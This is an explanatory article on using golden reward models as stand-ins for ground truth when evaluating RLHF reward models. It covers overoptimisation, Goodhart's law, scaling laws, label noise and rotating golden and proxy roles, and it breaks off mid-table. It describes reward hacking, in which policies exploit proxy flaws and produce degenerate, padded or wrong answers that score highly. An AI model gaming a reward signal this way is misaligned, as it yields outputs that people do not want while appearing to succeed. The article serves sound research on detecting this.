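# Synthetic reward models as stand-ins for ground truth in reward model evaluation

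## Reward models and why their true target cannot be queried

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to what people want. Developers first train the reward model on human choices between responses, then train the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to score well on it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) lists two other uses: selecting training data, and ranking candidate outputs before one goes to the user.

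A reward model's score estimates something that nobody has observed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned reward model as a proxy for a ground truth reward "that is assumed to govern human preferences". People can report which of two answers they prefer, but they cannot write down the function behind that choice or run it on an answer they have not seen. A developer who suspects a reward model is wrong therefore has little to check it against except the pairs that somebody has already labelled.

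### From a choice to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a young man asks for tips for his first date, a bicycle ride to the beach the next day. Summary A mentions the cycling and his nerves. Summary B leaves both out and asks what to bring. A labeller, someone paid to compare responses, has to pick the summary that better conveys the post to a reader who will never see it. Suppose the labeller picks A.

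The Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, links such choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

With r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the probability is 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability. A reward of 1.5 means nothing on its own, and two reward models may use different scales. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

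The reward model was a language model that could already summarise, with an added final layer that outputs one number. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's actual choice. If the model scores A 1.0 higher than B, this loss is 0.31 when the labeller picked A and 1.31 when the labeller picked B. If a hundred labellers split 73 to 27 in favour of A, training would move the gap towards 1.0 and hold it there, so the size of a gap reflects how divided people are. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) got more comparisons from each prompt by having labellers rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

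A trained reward model is usually tested on accuracy, the share of response pairs it orders as the labellers did. If a test item has several rejected responses, the model must score the preferred one above all of them to be counted correct. Shang and colleagues attribute the measure's popularity to convenience, since it requires preference labels but no access to the true reward. Accuracy ignores the size of the score difference, so a correct ordering by 0.01 counts as much as one by 5. Every misordered pair also counts the same, regardless of how it would affect a policy in training.

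### Optimising against the score

Best-of-n sampling selects among a policy's outputs without changing its weights. For the beach post, the policy might generate 16 summaries, which the reward model scores, and the highest-scoring summary becomes the answer. Increasing n selects more strongly for the reward model's score and moves the answers further from the policy's ordinary behaviour.

Researchers measure that departure with the KL divergence. Take the responses that the optimised policy π writes, ask of each how much likelier it is now than under the initial policy π₀, and average the logarithms:

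KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Identical policies have a divergence of zero, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this comes to 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. To derive the formula, rank everything the initial policy might write by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that factor over the winning responses is the expression above. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, not always its exact value. For example, a policy that always writes the same sentence will still write it after best-of-1,000, so its divergence is zero.

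Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm and changes the weights themselves. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the responses that beat expectations somewhat more probable, in steps of limited size. Then it goes round again with the altered policy. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, so that the quantity PPO maximises is

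r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

With β at 0.05, a response that has become about seven times as likely as it was (a log ratio of 2) has 0.1 subtracted from its reward. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

Divergence from the initial policy grows at very different rates under best-of-n and PPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, with a divergence that grows roughly as log n and reaches only about 10 nats even at n = 60,000. Under PPO without a penalty, each step starts where the last one ended, and they found that divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They warn against using divergence to compare the amount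 of optimisation across methods.

### Overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

A high score can come from a good response or from a mistake in the reward model. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy is optimised for too long, so that the proxy's score keeps rising while the reference reward stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judgements as the reference. They optimised policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human preferences. The same problem occurs in much larger systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls it reward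 hacking and links training on the company's helpfulness reward model to worse performance on tasks that require complex reasoning.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Similarly, in an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team chosen only for height will be less exceptional in skill than in height. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation produces responses so unusual that the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, the score tracks something that accompanies quality without causing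 it, so producing more of it does not improve quality. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

Gao and colleagues applied the scheme to reward models, with answer length as their example. In the extremal case, longer answers were better throughout the training data, but the policy then starts writing pages. In the causal case, informative answers merely tend to be long, and the policy learns to pad. Stiennon and colleagues found evidence for the worry about length when they had labellers improve summaries by small edits. Among the edits that shortened a summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

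Regressional error alone cannot explain a decline in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 above average on the proxy has an expected true reward 1 above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but expected true reward still rises with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturns they measured mainly to extremal error. They did not expect adversarial effects because they judged the models of 2022 too weak for such strategies, and they cautioned that their trends might break once models became capable of them.

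### Why people cannot serve as the reference

When human judgment is the target, asking humans for labels works for a fixed test set but not during optimisation. The responses that matter during optimisation are new ones, written by a policy that did not exist when the original labels were collected. Labelling the training comparisons for the Reddit summaries, about 65,000 in the released dataset, took thousands of hours. The largest best-of-n experiment that Gao and colleagues ran, at n = 60,000, produces six million responses from only 100 prompts. They add that the effects under study are small, so even a rough curve requires many labels.

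Human labellers also disagree with one another. Those who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on 77.3%. OpenAI researchers on the summarisation project agreed on 73%. This disagreement limits the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly drawn labeller on only about 73% to 84% of pairs. The low end applies if the disagreement comes entirely from toss-ups, and the high end if it is spread evenly across all pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were 72.4% accurate on the labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% accurate on other labellers. A score of 72.4% could therefore belong to a nearly perfect model or to one that errs on many pairs where most people agree.

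A second gap, between the labels and what people want, remains however well the reward model fits the labels. The InstructGPT labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the writers intended. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier OpenAI summarisation project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The human evaluators approved of this behaviour, so training on a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have produced it too.

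### The two usual evaluations

In practice developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark or by the policy it produces.

The best-known benchmark, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), has 2,985 trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A fifth section, with half the weight of the others, draws on older preference datasets. The reward model scores both responses and is correct if it scores the chosen one higher, so guessing gets 50%. Annotator disagreement limits accuracy to between 60% and 70% on some older test sets. To avoid this ceiling, Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder, with one correct response among four for most items and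 a chance level of 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't show whether a reward model with a better score produces a better policy. Malik and colleagues tested this and found that, across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with downstream task results under best-of-16 sampling. The relationship was weaker under PPO. Across 17 reward models, the benchmark helped identify the bad ones, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, and some top scorers did little for the policy because they came from a different model lineage than it did. They conclude that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for this difference between benchmark accuracy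 and the quality of the resulting policy.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models (language models that give their verdicts in text) that scored similarly on three benchmarks. It then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while one policy kept improving, the other's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

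Judging the policy gets closer to what matters, but it is slow and takes a lot of compute. Training a single policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days for the larger summarisation model. The compute is perhaps the lesser problem. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that a disappointing policy does not reveal whether the reward model learned the wrong thing or the optimisation went badly. Optimisation can go badly even with a flawless reward. Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of policies, that training on the true reward can stall around mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time.

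Training one policy on the proxy and another, with identical settings, on the true reward would separate the two faults. The policy regret is how far the proxy-trained policy falls short of the other. This comparison requires a true reward that can score any response on request, which human preferences cannot provide, so Gao and colleagues, and later Wen and colleagues, used another reward model in its place, called the golden reward model.

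## What a golden reward model is and how it replaces human labels

A golden reward model is a reward model whose scores researchers treat as ground truth during an experiment. It need not differ from other reward models in architecture or training. "Golden" (many papers say "gold") describes the model's role, so the same model can be golden in one study and a proxy, the model under evaluation, in another.

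A golden reward model replaces human judgement at two stages. Before the proxy exists, the golden model labels its training data. Researchers sample two responses to a prompt, score both with the golden model and record the higher-scoring one as preferred, where a developer would normally ask a person to choose. Once a policy has trained on the proxy, the golden model scores the policy's responses in place of a person. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used one 7-billion-parameter model at both stages and a proxy a hundredth of its size. The proxy's scores rose throughout training, while the golden scores collapsed after a few thousand steps. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the overoptimised policy wrote that companies should "ensure quality and quality and quality" and continued in the same way. The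 proxy scored this response at 7.1 and the golden model scored it at −0.9.

Using the golden model both to label the proxy's training data and to score the final policy makes a bad result easier to interpret. If people had labelled the data instead, a low golden score might just mean that the golden model scores responses differently from how those people would. When the labels and the final scores come from the same function, any shortfall must come from the proxy's failure to learn that function or from the optimisation. Researchers can also measure policy regret by training a second policy directly on the golden model and comparing the two policies' golden scores.

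### Exact oracles, judges and simulated annotators

Golden reward models are easy to confuse with exact oracles, which are correct by construction, like a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. A golden reward model is correct only because the experimenters define its scores as the truth. If it overrates long answers, long answers count as better in the experiment.

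A language model that reads two responses and states in text which is better can serve as the golden reward model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained such a judge to compare short stories. It outputs only "A" or "B", so there is no golden reward to average. They had it compare stories from different stages of policy training and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as in chess.

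A simulated annotator bases its labels on a reward that the researchers treat as true, but it is designed to sometimes return the wrong label, as a careless person might. The errors affect only the training labels, and researchers still score the finished policy on the error-free reward.

### Origins in reinforcement learning

Researchers simulated human comparisons before anyone used such comparisons to train chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. These tasks come with a reward function, such as the game score, which the researchers hid from the agent. They could then replace the human with what they called a synthetic oracle, which picked the clip that had earned more of the hidden reward. They could also use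 that reward to evaluate the trained agent.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the same tasks with human labels, which allows a direct comparison. On the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. On most Atari games, they did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched a synthetic set 40% smaller. The researchers suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling speed as causes. But in two cases human labels worked better than the computed reward. The instructions for a four-legged robot called Ant told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which the game score does not. Each human curve comes from a single run, so the exact ratios deserve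 little weight.

With access to the hidden reward, Christiano and colleagues could also see an early case of overoptimisation. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over.

A synthetic oracle that never errs is an unrealistic teacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of two walking and two robotic manipulation tasks in which the simulated teacher has adjustable faults. Given two clips, their algorithm works as follows:

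1. If neither clip earns enough reward to reach a set threshold, it skips the query.
2. If the two totals are nearly the same, it marks the clips as equally good.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry model, after multiplying the reward gap by a "rationality" constant. At zero the choice is random, and as the constant grows the better clip always wins.
4. With a fixed probability, it flips the answer.

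The algorithm can also simulate short-sightedness by giving less weight to earlier moments of a clip. With a discount factor of 0.9, a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

Steps 3 and 4 produce different kinds of error. With a rationality constant of 1, the teacher picks the better clip 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 99.3% of the time when they differ by 5. A teacher that flips one answer in ten is right 90% of the time in both cases. Christiano and colleagues had included the second kind of error in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answered at random, because they reasoned that people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious.

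Lee and colleagues divided the return of each agent by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. Policy regret compares the same two returns by subtraction. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly when the teacher could give wrong ones. Letting the teacher skip queries or declare ties did not have this effect, and on a hard four-legged walking task it was more useful than having the teacher always pick a winner. A method that works with a perfect simulated reference can therefore fail with an imperfect one, depending on the type of imperfection.

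### The pipeline of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Language tasks such as summarising a post have no hidden game score from which to compute comparisons. Gao and colleagues filled the gap with the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on human-written demonstrations to get the initial policy, which has 1.2 billion parameters in most of the experiments.
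2. Sample pairs of responses from the policy, score them with the golden model, and record the higher-scoring response as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out a tenth for testing.
3. Train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000.
4. Optimise the policy against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling or with PPO.
5. Score the resulting responses with both the proxy and the golden model, and plot the scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy.

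Because a reward's zero point is arbitrary, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the initial policy's average reward zero. They also rescaled the golden scores to a variance of 1, so a golden reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

The proxies needed a further correction because of how the labels were made in step 2. Suppose the golden scores of two responses differ by 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the higher-scoring response should win 55% of comparisons, but the labeling rule marks it as preferred every time. A proxy trained on such labels becomes overconfident and spreads its scores too widely. Gao and colleagues recalibrated each proxy by multiplying its scores by a single factor, chosen to bring its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the golden model's on held-out pairs. This doesn't change how the proxy ranks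 responses, so best-of-n picks the same ones as before.

### Two laws for the golden reward

Plotted against divergence, the golden reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the curves well. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the golden reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and depend on the proxy's size, its training data and the optimisation method. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) In the best-of-n law, α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how quickly that rate falls. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by testing candidates against their curves rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning law cannot hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

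The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the golden reward is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, with a golden reward of 1.25. By the formula for best-of-n divergence, this corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

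| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Golden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain in this example comes from the first 16 samples. The golden reward declines slowly after its peak because each further nat of divergence requires almost three times as many samples. It would return to its starting level only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples.

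For reinforcement learning, the same calculation shows that the golden reward peaks at log d = α/β − 1, where it equals β·d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, which is a divergence of about 20 nats, and the golden reward there is about 1.8.

A formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves after the fact, so Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n law on new data. They chose its form using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The law accurately predicted the new part of the curve. In the worked example, the curve has flattened but not yet turned down by 1,000 samples, so this kind of prediction can be demanding. For the reinforcement learning law, they only refitted the coefficients to the early part of curves they had already seen and checked the predictions against the rest.

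Larger proxies had a smaller β. Under reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all proxy sizes, so size affected only how fast the gains diminished. In the best-of-n law, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the reward there. The amount of data also mattered, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The policy's size made little difference to overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its golden reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

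### What the design choices assume

Anyone running this kind of experiment has to decide how large the golden model should be, how to turn its scores into labels, and whether to add errors.

The golden model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Coste, Anwar and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' pipeline from openly available parts. Their golden model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, and was trained on human preference data. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This setup assumes that a small network falls short of a large one in roughly the way that a reward model falls short of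 people. The difference in size guarantees that the proxy will make some errors, but not that they will be the same errors it would make with human labels, since both networks are language models trained on similar text.

Labels can be deterministic, with the higher-scoring response always preferred, or sampled, with that response preferred at the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. Deterministic labels simulate annotators who never disagree and can detect any difference, however small. Gao and colleagues tried sampling but returned to deterministic labels, which are less realistic, because sampling made the results noisier.

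More recent work suggests that this choice matters less for the overall shape of the curve than one might fear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran the experiment with both kinds of label and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how the achievable golden reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, as well as on the permitted divergence, K, and found that it grows roughly as

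√min(log M, K)

In their simplified mathematical model, the golden rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of m such draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so no use of the data can do much better than √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the average. A policy with divergence K can also gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, which accounts for the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where reward rises in proportion to d. The lower of the two limits applies. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the data limit by only about 41%. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments and still fit when the labels were noisy, though in the theory noise reduces the reward that a policy is guaranteed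 to reach.

In half of their experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the golden model's labels at random, because human annotators agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. In B-Pref's terms, this is a teacher that makes mistakes at a fixed rate, even when the right answer is obvious. The test is harsher than the 25% figure suggests, because two annotators who each independently flip a quarter of the true labels agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, which is near the bottom of the human range. For 75% agreement, each would have to flip only about 15%.

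The noise changed one conclusion about ensembles, in which several proxies trained with different random seeds score each response together. Best-of-n on the average score of five proxies overoptimised with flipped labels but not with clean ones, so testing only with clean labels would have made plain averaging look safe. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the proxies disagreed, prevented overoptimisation in both conditions.

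### Golden models in 2025 and 2026

Older golden models remain in use. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) reused the AlpacaFarm reward model from Coste and colleagues, along with the option of 25% label noise, which makes their results easy to compare with earlier ones. They also ran an experiment with no golden model. They scored 60,000 responses to one prompt with a proxy and defined the true reward as equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the proxy score rose. Even with only the top 5% reversed, a softer version of best-of-n that does not always pick the top scorer earned about 10% more true reward than standard best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. The researchers knew exactly where the proxy was wrong, but only because they had chosen where to put the error.

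Other groups use a strong current model as the golden model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) tested a training method that gives less weight to a response when a small change in the proxy would move its score from one side of the average to the other. For the smaller policies, the golden model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, chosen because it ranked near the top of RewardBench. For policies of about 3 billion parameters, it was GPT-4.1 Nano, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on the grounds that the golden model has to be more capable than the proxy. Choosing a golden model by its benchmark rank means relying on its accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, which does not guarantee a good policy.

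Ono and colleagues also used win rates computed with the golden model on the evaluation prompts to select the settings of every method they compared. Because all the methods were tuned this way, the comparison between them is reasonably fair. However, the absolute win rates are higher than a developer should expect, since nobody can consult the true preferences at every step of tuning.

They also checked whether their ranking depended on the golden model. On a summarisation task scored by Skywork, the new method beat human-written reference summaries 60.0% of the time, against 21.0% for the standard algorithm it modifies. The figures were 43.7% and 13.3% when scored by Gemma-3-27B, a Google model from a different family, and 78.5% and 28.6% when scored by GPT-4.1 Nano. The win rates varied widely, but the new method stayed ahead under all three scorers, and the order of the three other methods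 was also the same under Gemma. However, the check replaced Skywork only as the scorer, and the proxies were still trained on Skywork's labels.

| Study | Year | Golden reference | Proxies | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | InstructGPT reward model, 6B | GPT-3 models, 3M–3B | Deterministic |
| Coste and colleagues | 2023 | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | Pythia, 7M–1.3B | Clean or 25% flipped |
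| Khalaf and colleagues | 2025 | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | Pythia, 44M | Clean or 25% flipped |
| Ono and colleagues | 2026 | Skywork-Reward, 8B, or GPT-4.1 Nano | Pythia and Qwen2.5, mostly 1B–3B | Golden model's choice |
| Aouad and colleagues | 2026 | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Qwen3, 0.6B–4B | Deterministic or sampled |
| Raychev and colleagues | 2026 | Judge trained from Qwen3-32B | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | Judge's verdict |

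In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. The largest proxy has more than twice as many parameters as the 2022 golden model, so a golden model is "large" only relative to the proxies in the same study. The studies differ in whether the golden model and the proxies share pretraining. Aouad and colleagues label data for Qwen3 proxies with a model built on Llama, whereas Raychev and colleagues use Qwen3 models for both.

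The work of Raychev and colleagues shows most clearly how many steps separate a golden model from people. Their source data are pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. The story with more votes counted as preferred, although no one had been asked to compare the two. They trained the golden model on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel other pairs, trained the proxies on those labels, and trained the policies on the proxies' outputs.

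In this set-up, a proxy's accuracy is how often it predicts the golden judge's choice. One 4-billion-parameter proxy reached 83.2% on the same held-out stories where the judge agreed with the voters 79% of the time. The proxy would agree with the voters on about 96% of pairs if it differed from the judge only where the judge was wrong, but on only 62% if it differed only where the judge was right. The 83.2% and 79% figures aren't enough to determine which is closer to the actual rate.

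### What the simulation leaves out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it reproduces only one of two sources of overoptimisation, the gap between the proxy and the labels. It leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, as in the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its ball.

One sample from Gao and colleagues' results shows a golden reward model scoring a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 against a small proxy returned "A sponge", the right answer, with a golden score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the selected answer was about a tornado, and the golden score fell to −0.34, as one would expect from overoptimisation. With 30,000 samples, it was a long-winded sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, and the golden score was 0.55. Because the experiment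 treats the golden score as ground truth, the pothole answer counts as better than "A sponge". Gao and colleagues caution that scores on single questions are much less regular than the averages, so this example is weak evidence about their curves. But averaging over more questions would not reveal an error that the golden model makes consistently.

Optimisation can make such errors more likely. A golden model learns from human judgements of ordinary responses, but the experiment applies it to the output of policies pushed far from ordinary behaviour. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's 79% agreement with the votes was measured on stories by people and does not establish that its preferences are reliable on what an optimised policy writes. They describe their ranking of two kinds of proxy as conditional on the golden judge, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was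 inconclusive overall.

Gao and colleagues also warn that results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to real ones, because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. If the proxy and the golden model both overrate padded answers, a policy that learns to pad will score higher on both, and the experiment will show an improvement that people would not see.

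## Rotating the golden and proxy roles among several reward models

The result of an experiment with a single golden reward model may depend on the peculiarities of that model. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) instead trained ten reward models and treated each as golden in turn, with the other nine as proxies. To test whether a proxy's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it produces, they needed many pairs of golden and proxy models, with an accuracy and a policy regret for each pair.

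### Policy regret and the normalised drop ratio

Let J(π) stand for the average golden reward of the responses that a policy π writes. A policy with more freedom to drift from its starting point can usually reach a higher J, so Wen and colleagues define policy regret among policies within a fixed KL divergence λ of the initial one:

regret(π) = [J_max − J(π)] / [J_max − J_min]

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest values of J within the limit. A regret of 0 means no permitted policy would have done better, and a regret of 1 means none would have done worse.

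Nobody can compute this for a language model. Finding J_max would take a perfect optimiser, and it is hard to make training stop at exactly the chosen divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore train a second policy, π*, on the golden model, with the same settings as the policy π trained on the proxy. They then compute the normalised drop ratio (NDR), where π₀ is the initial policy:

NDR = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)]

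Suppose the initial policy averages 0, the proxy-trained policy 0.6 and the golden-trained policy 1.0. The NDR is 0.6, so training on the proxy produced 60% of the gain from training on the golden model. If J_max is also 1.0 and J_min is −1, the regret is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

The paper confusingly labels the NDR "policy regret", although a higher NDR is better and a higher regret is worse. The positive correlation it reports between accuracy and "regret" therefore means that more accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, not worse ones.

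The NDR can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if the proxy-trained policy scores below the initial one, and above 1 if the proxy-trained policy beats the golden-trained one, which can happen when training on the golden model goes badly. The NDR becomes unstable when the golden-trained policy gains little. If that gain is 0.05, an error of 0.02 in measuring the proxy-trained policy moves the NDR by 0.4. Wen and colleagues found more extreme values under PPO than under best-of-n.

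The two algorithms also differ in how well they enforce the KL limit in the definition of regret. Best-of-n with a fixed n limits every policy to the same maximum divergence, about 6.2 nats for the n of 1,280 that Wen and colleagues used. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, so two policies trained with identical settings could end up at different KL divergences from the initial policy.

The NDR has no units, which is its most useful property for rotation. Doubling every golden score or adding 100 to each leaves the NDR unchanged, so a researcher can plot results under ten golden models together, even though each model has its own scale.

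### The algorithm and its cost

Wen and colleagues' main experiment works as follows:

1. Collect preference pairs. They merged eight public datasets and kept 112,400 pairs, of which they set aside 7,052 for validation.
2. Make ten copies of the training labels and flip a different share of the labels in each copy.
3. Train one reward model on each copy, starting every time from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.
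4. Optimise one policy against each reward model, again from the same starting point and with the same settings.
5. Have all ten reward models score the responses of all ten policies and of the initial policy. Subtracting the initial policy's average gives a ten-by-ten table of gains.
6. Name one model golden. Divide the gains in its row by the gain of its own policy, which gives nine NDRs. Compute each proxy's accuracy against the golden model on the test pairs.
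7. Repeat step 6 with each of the other models as golden.

Rotating the golden and proxy roles among ten reward models gives 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, while fixing one golden model would give nine. Both approaches require the same amount of training, because the NDR requires a policy trained on the golden model anyway. Doubling the number of models to 20 would double the training and raise the number of pairs to 380.

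Rotating the roles adds no work except scoring, and under best-of-n it adds no work at all. Wen and colleagues drew 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts and reported a total of 34,982,400 samplings and scorings for ten models. The scorings are unavoidable, but about 3.5 million samplings would be enough, because all ten policies choose among responses from the same initial policy and could share one pool. Once every reward model has scored that pool, a researcher can look up the golden score of any winning response, whichever model is golden.

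In step 2, Wen and colleagues arranged the flips so that two sets with shares α_i and α_j flipped differ in only |α_i − α_j| of their labels. A set with 15% flipped therefore contains every flip in a set with 10% flipped, and the two disagree on 5% of pairs. If the flips were independent, the two sets would disagree on 22%. As a result, the ten reward models form a single sequence from clean to noisy, and the noisy ones were trained on many of the same wrong labels.

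Wen and colleagues also rotated the roles under best-of-n among reward models that differed in other ways. In one variant, they trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data, so the smallest model sometimes serves as the golden model for one more than a hundred times its size. In another, they split the data into ten parts and trained the first model on one part, the second on two, and so on. The models in each variant can again be ordered along a single dimension, either model size or amount of training data.

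### A worked example with three models

This example shows the arithmetic with three invented reward models, A, B and C. Each row below gives the gains that one model measures for the three policies.

| Scored by | Policy trained on A | Policy trained on B | Policy trained on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose that A and B order 80% of test pairs the same way, A and C 65%, and B and C 70%. Dividing each row by the gain of the golden model's own policy gives six NDRs:

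| Golden model | Proxy | Accuracy | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.80 | 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.80 |
| A | C | 0.65 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50 |
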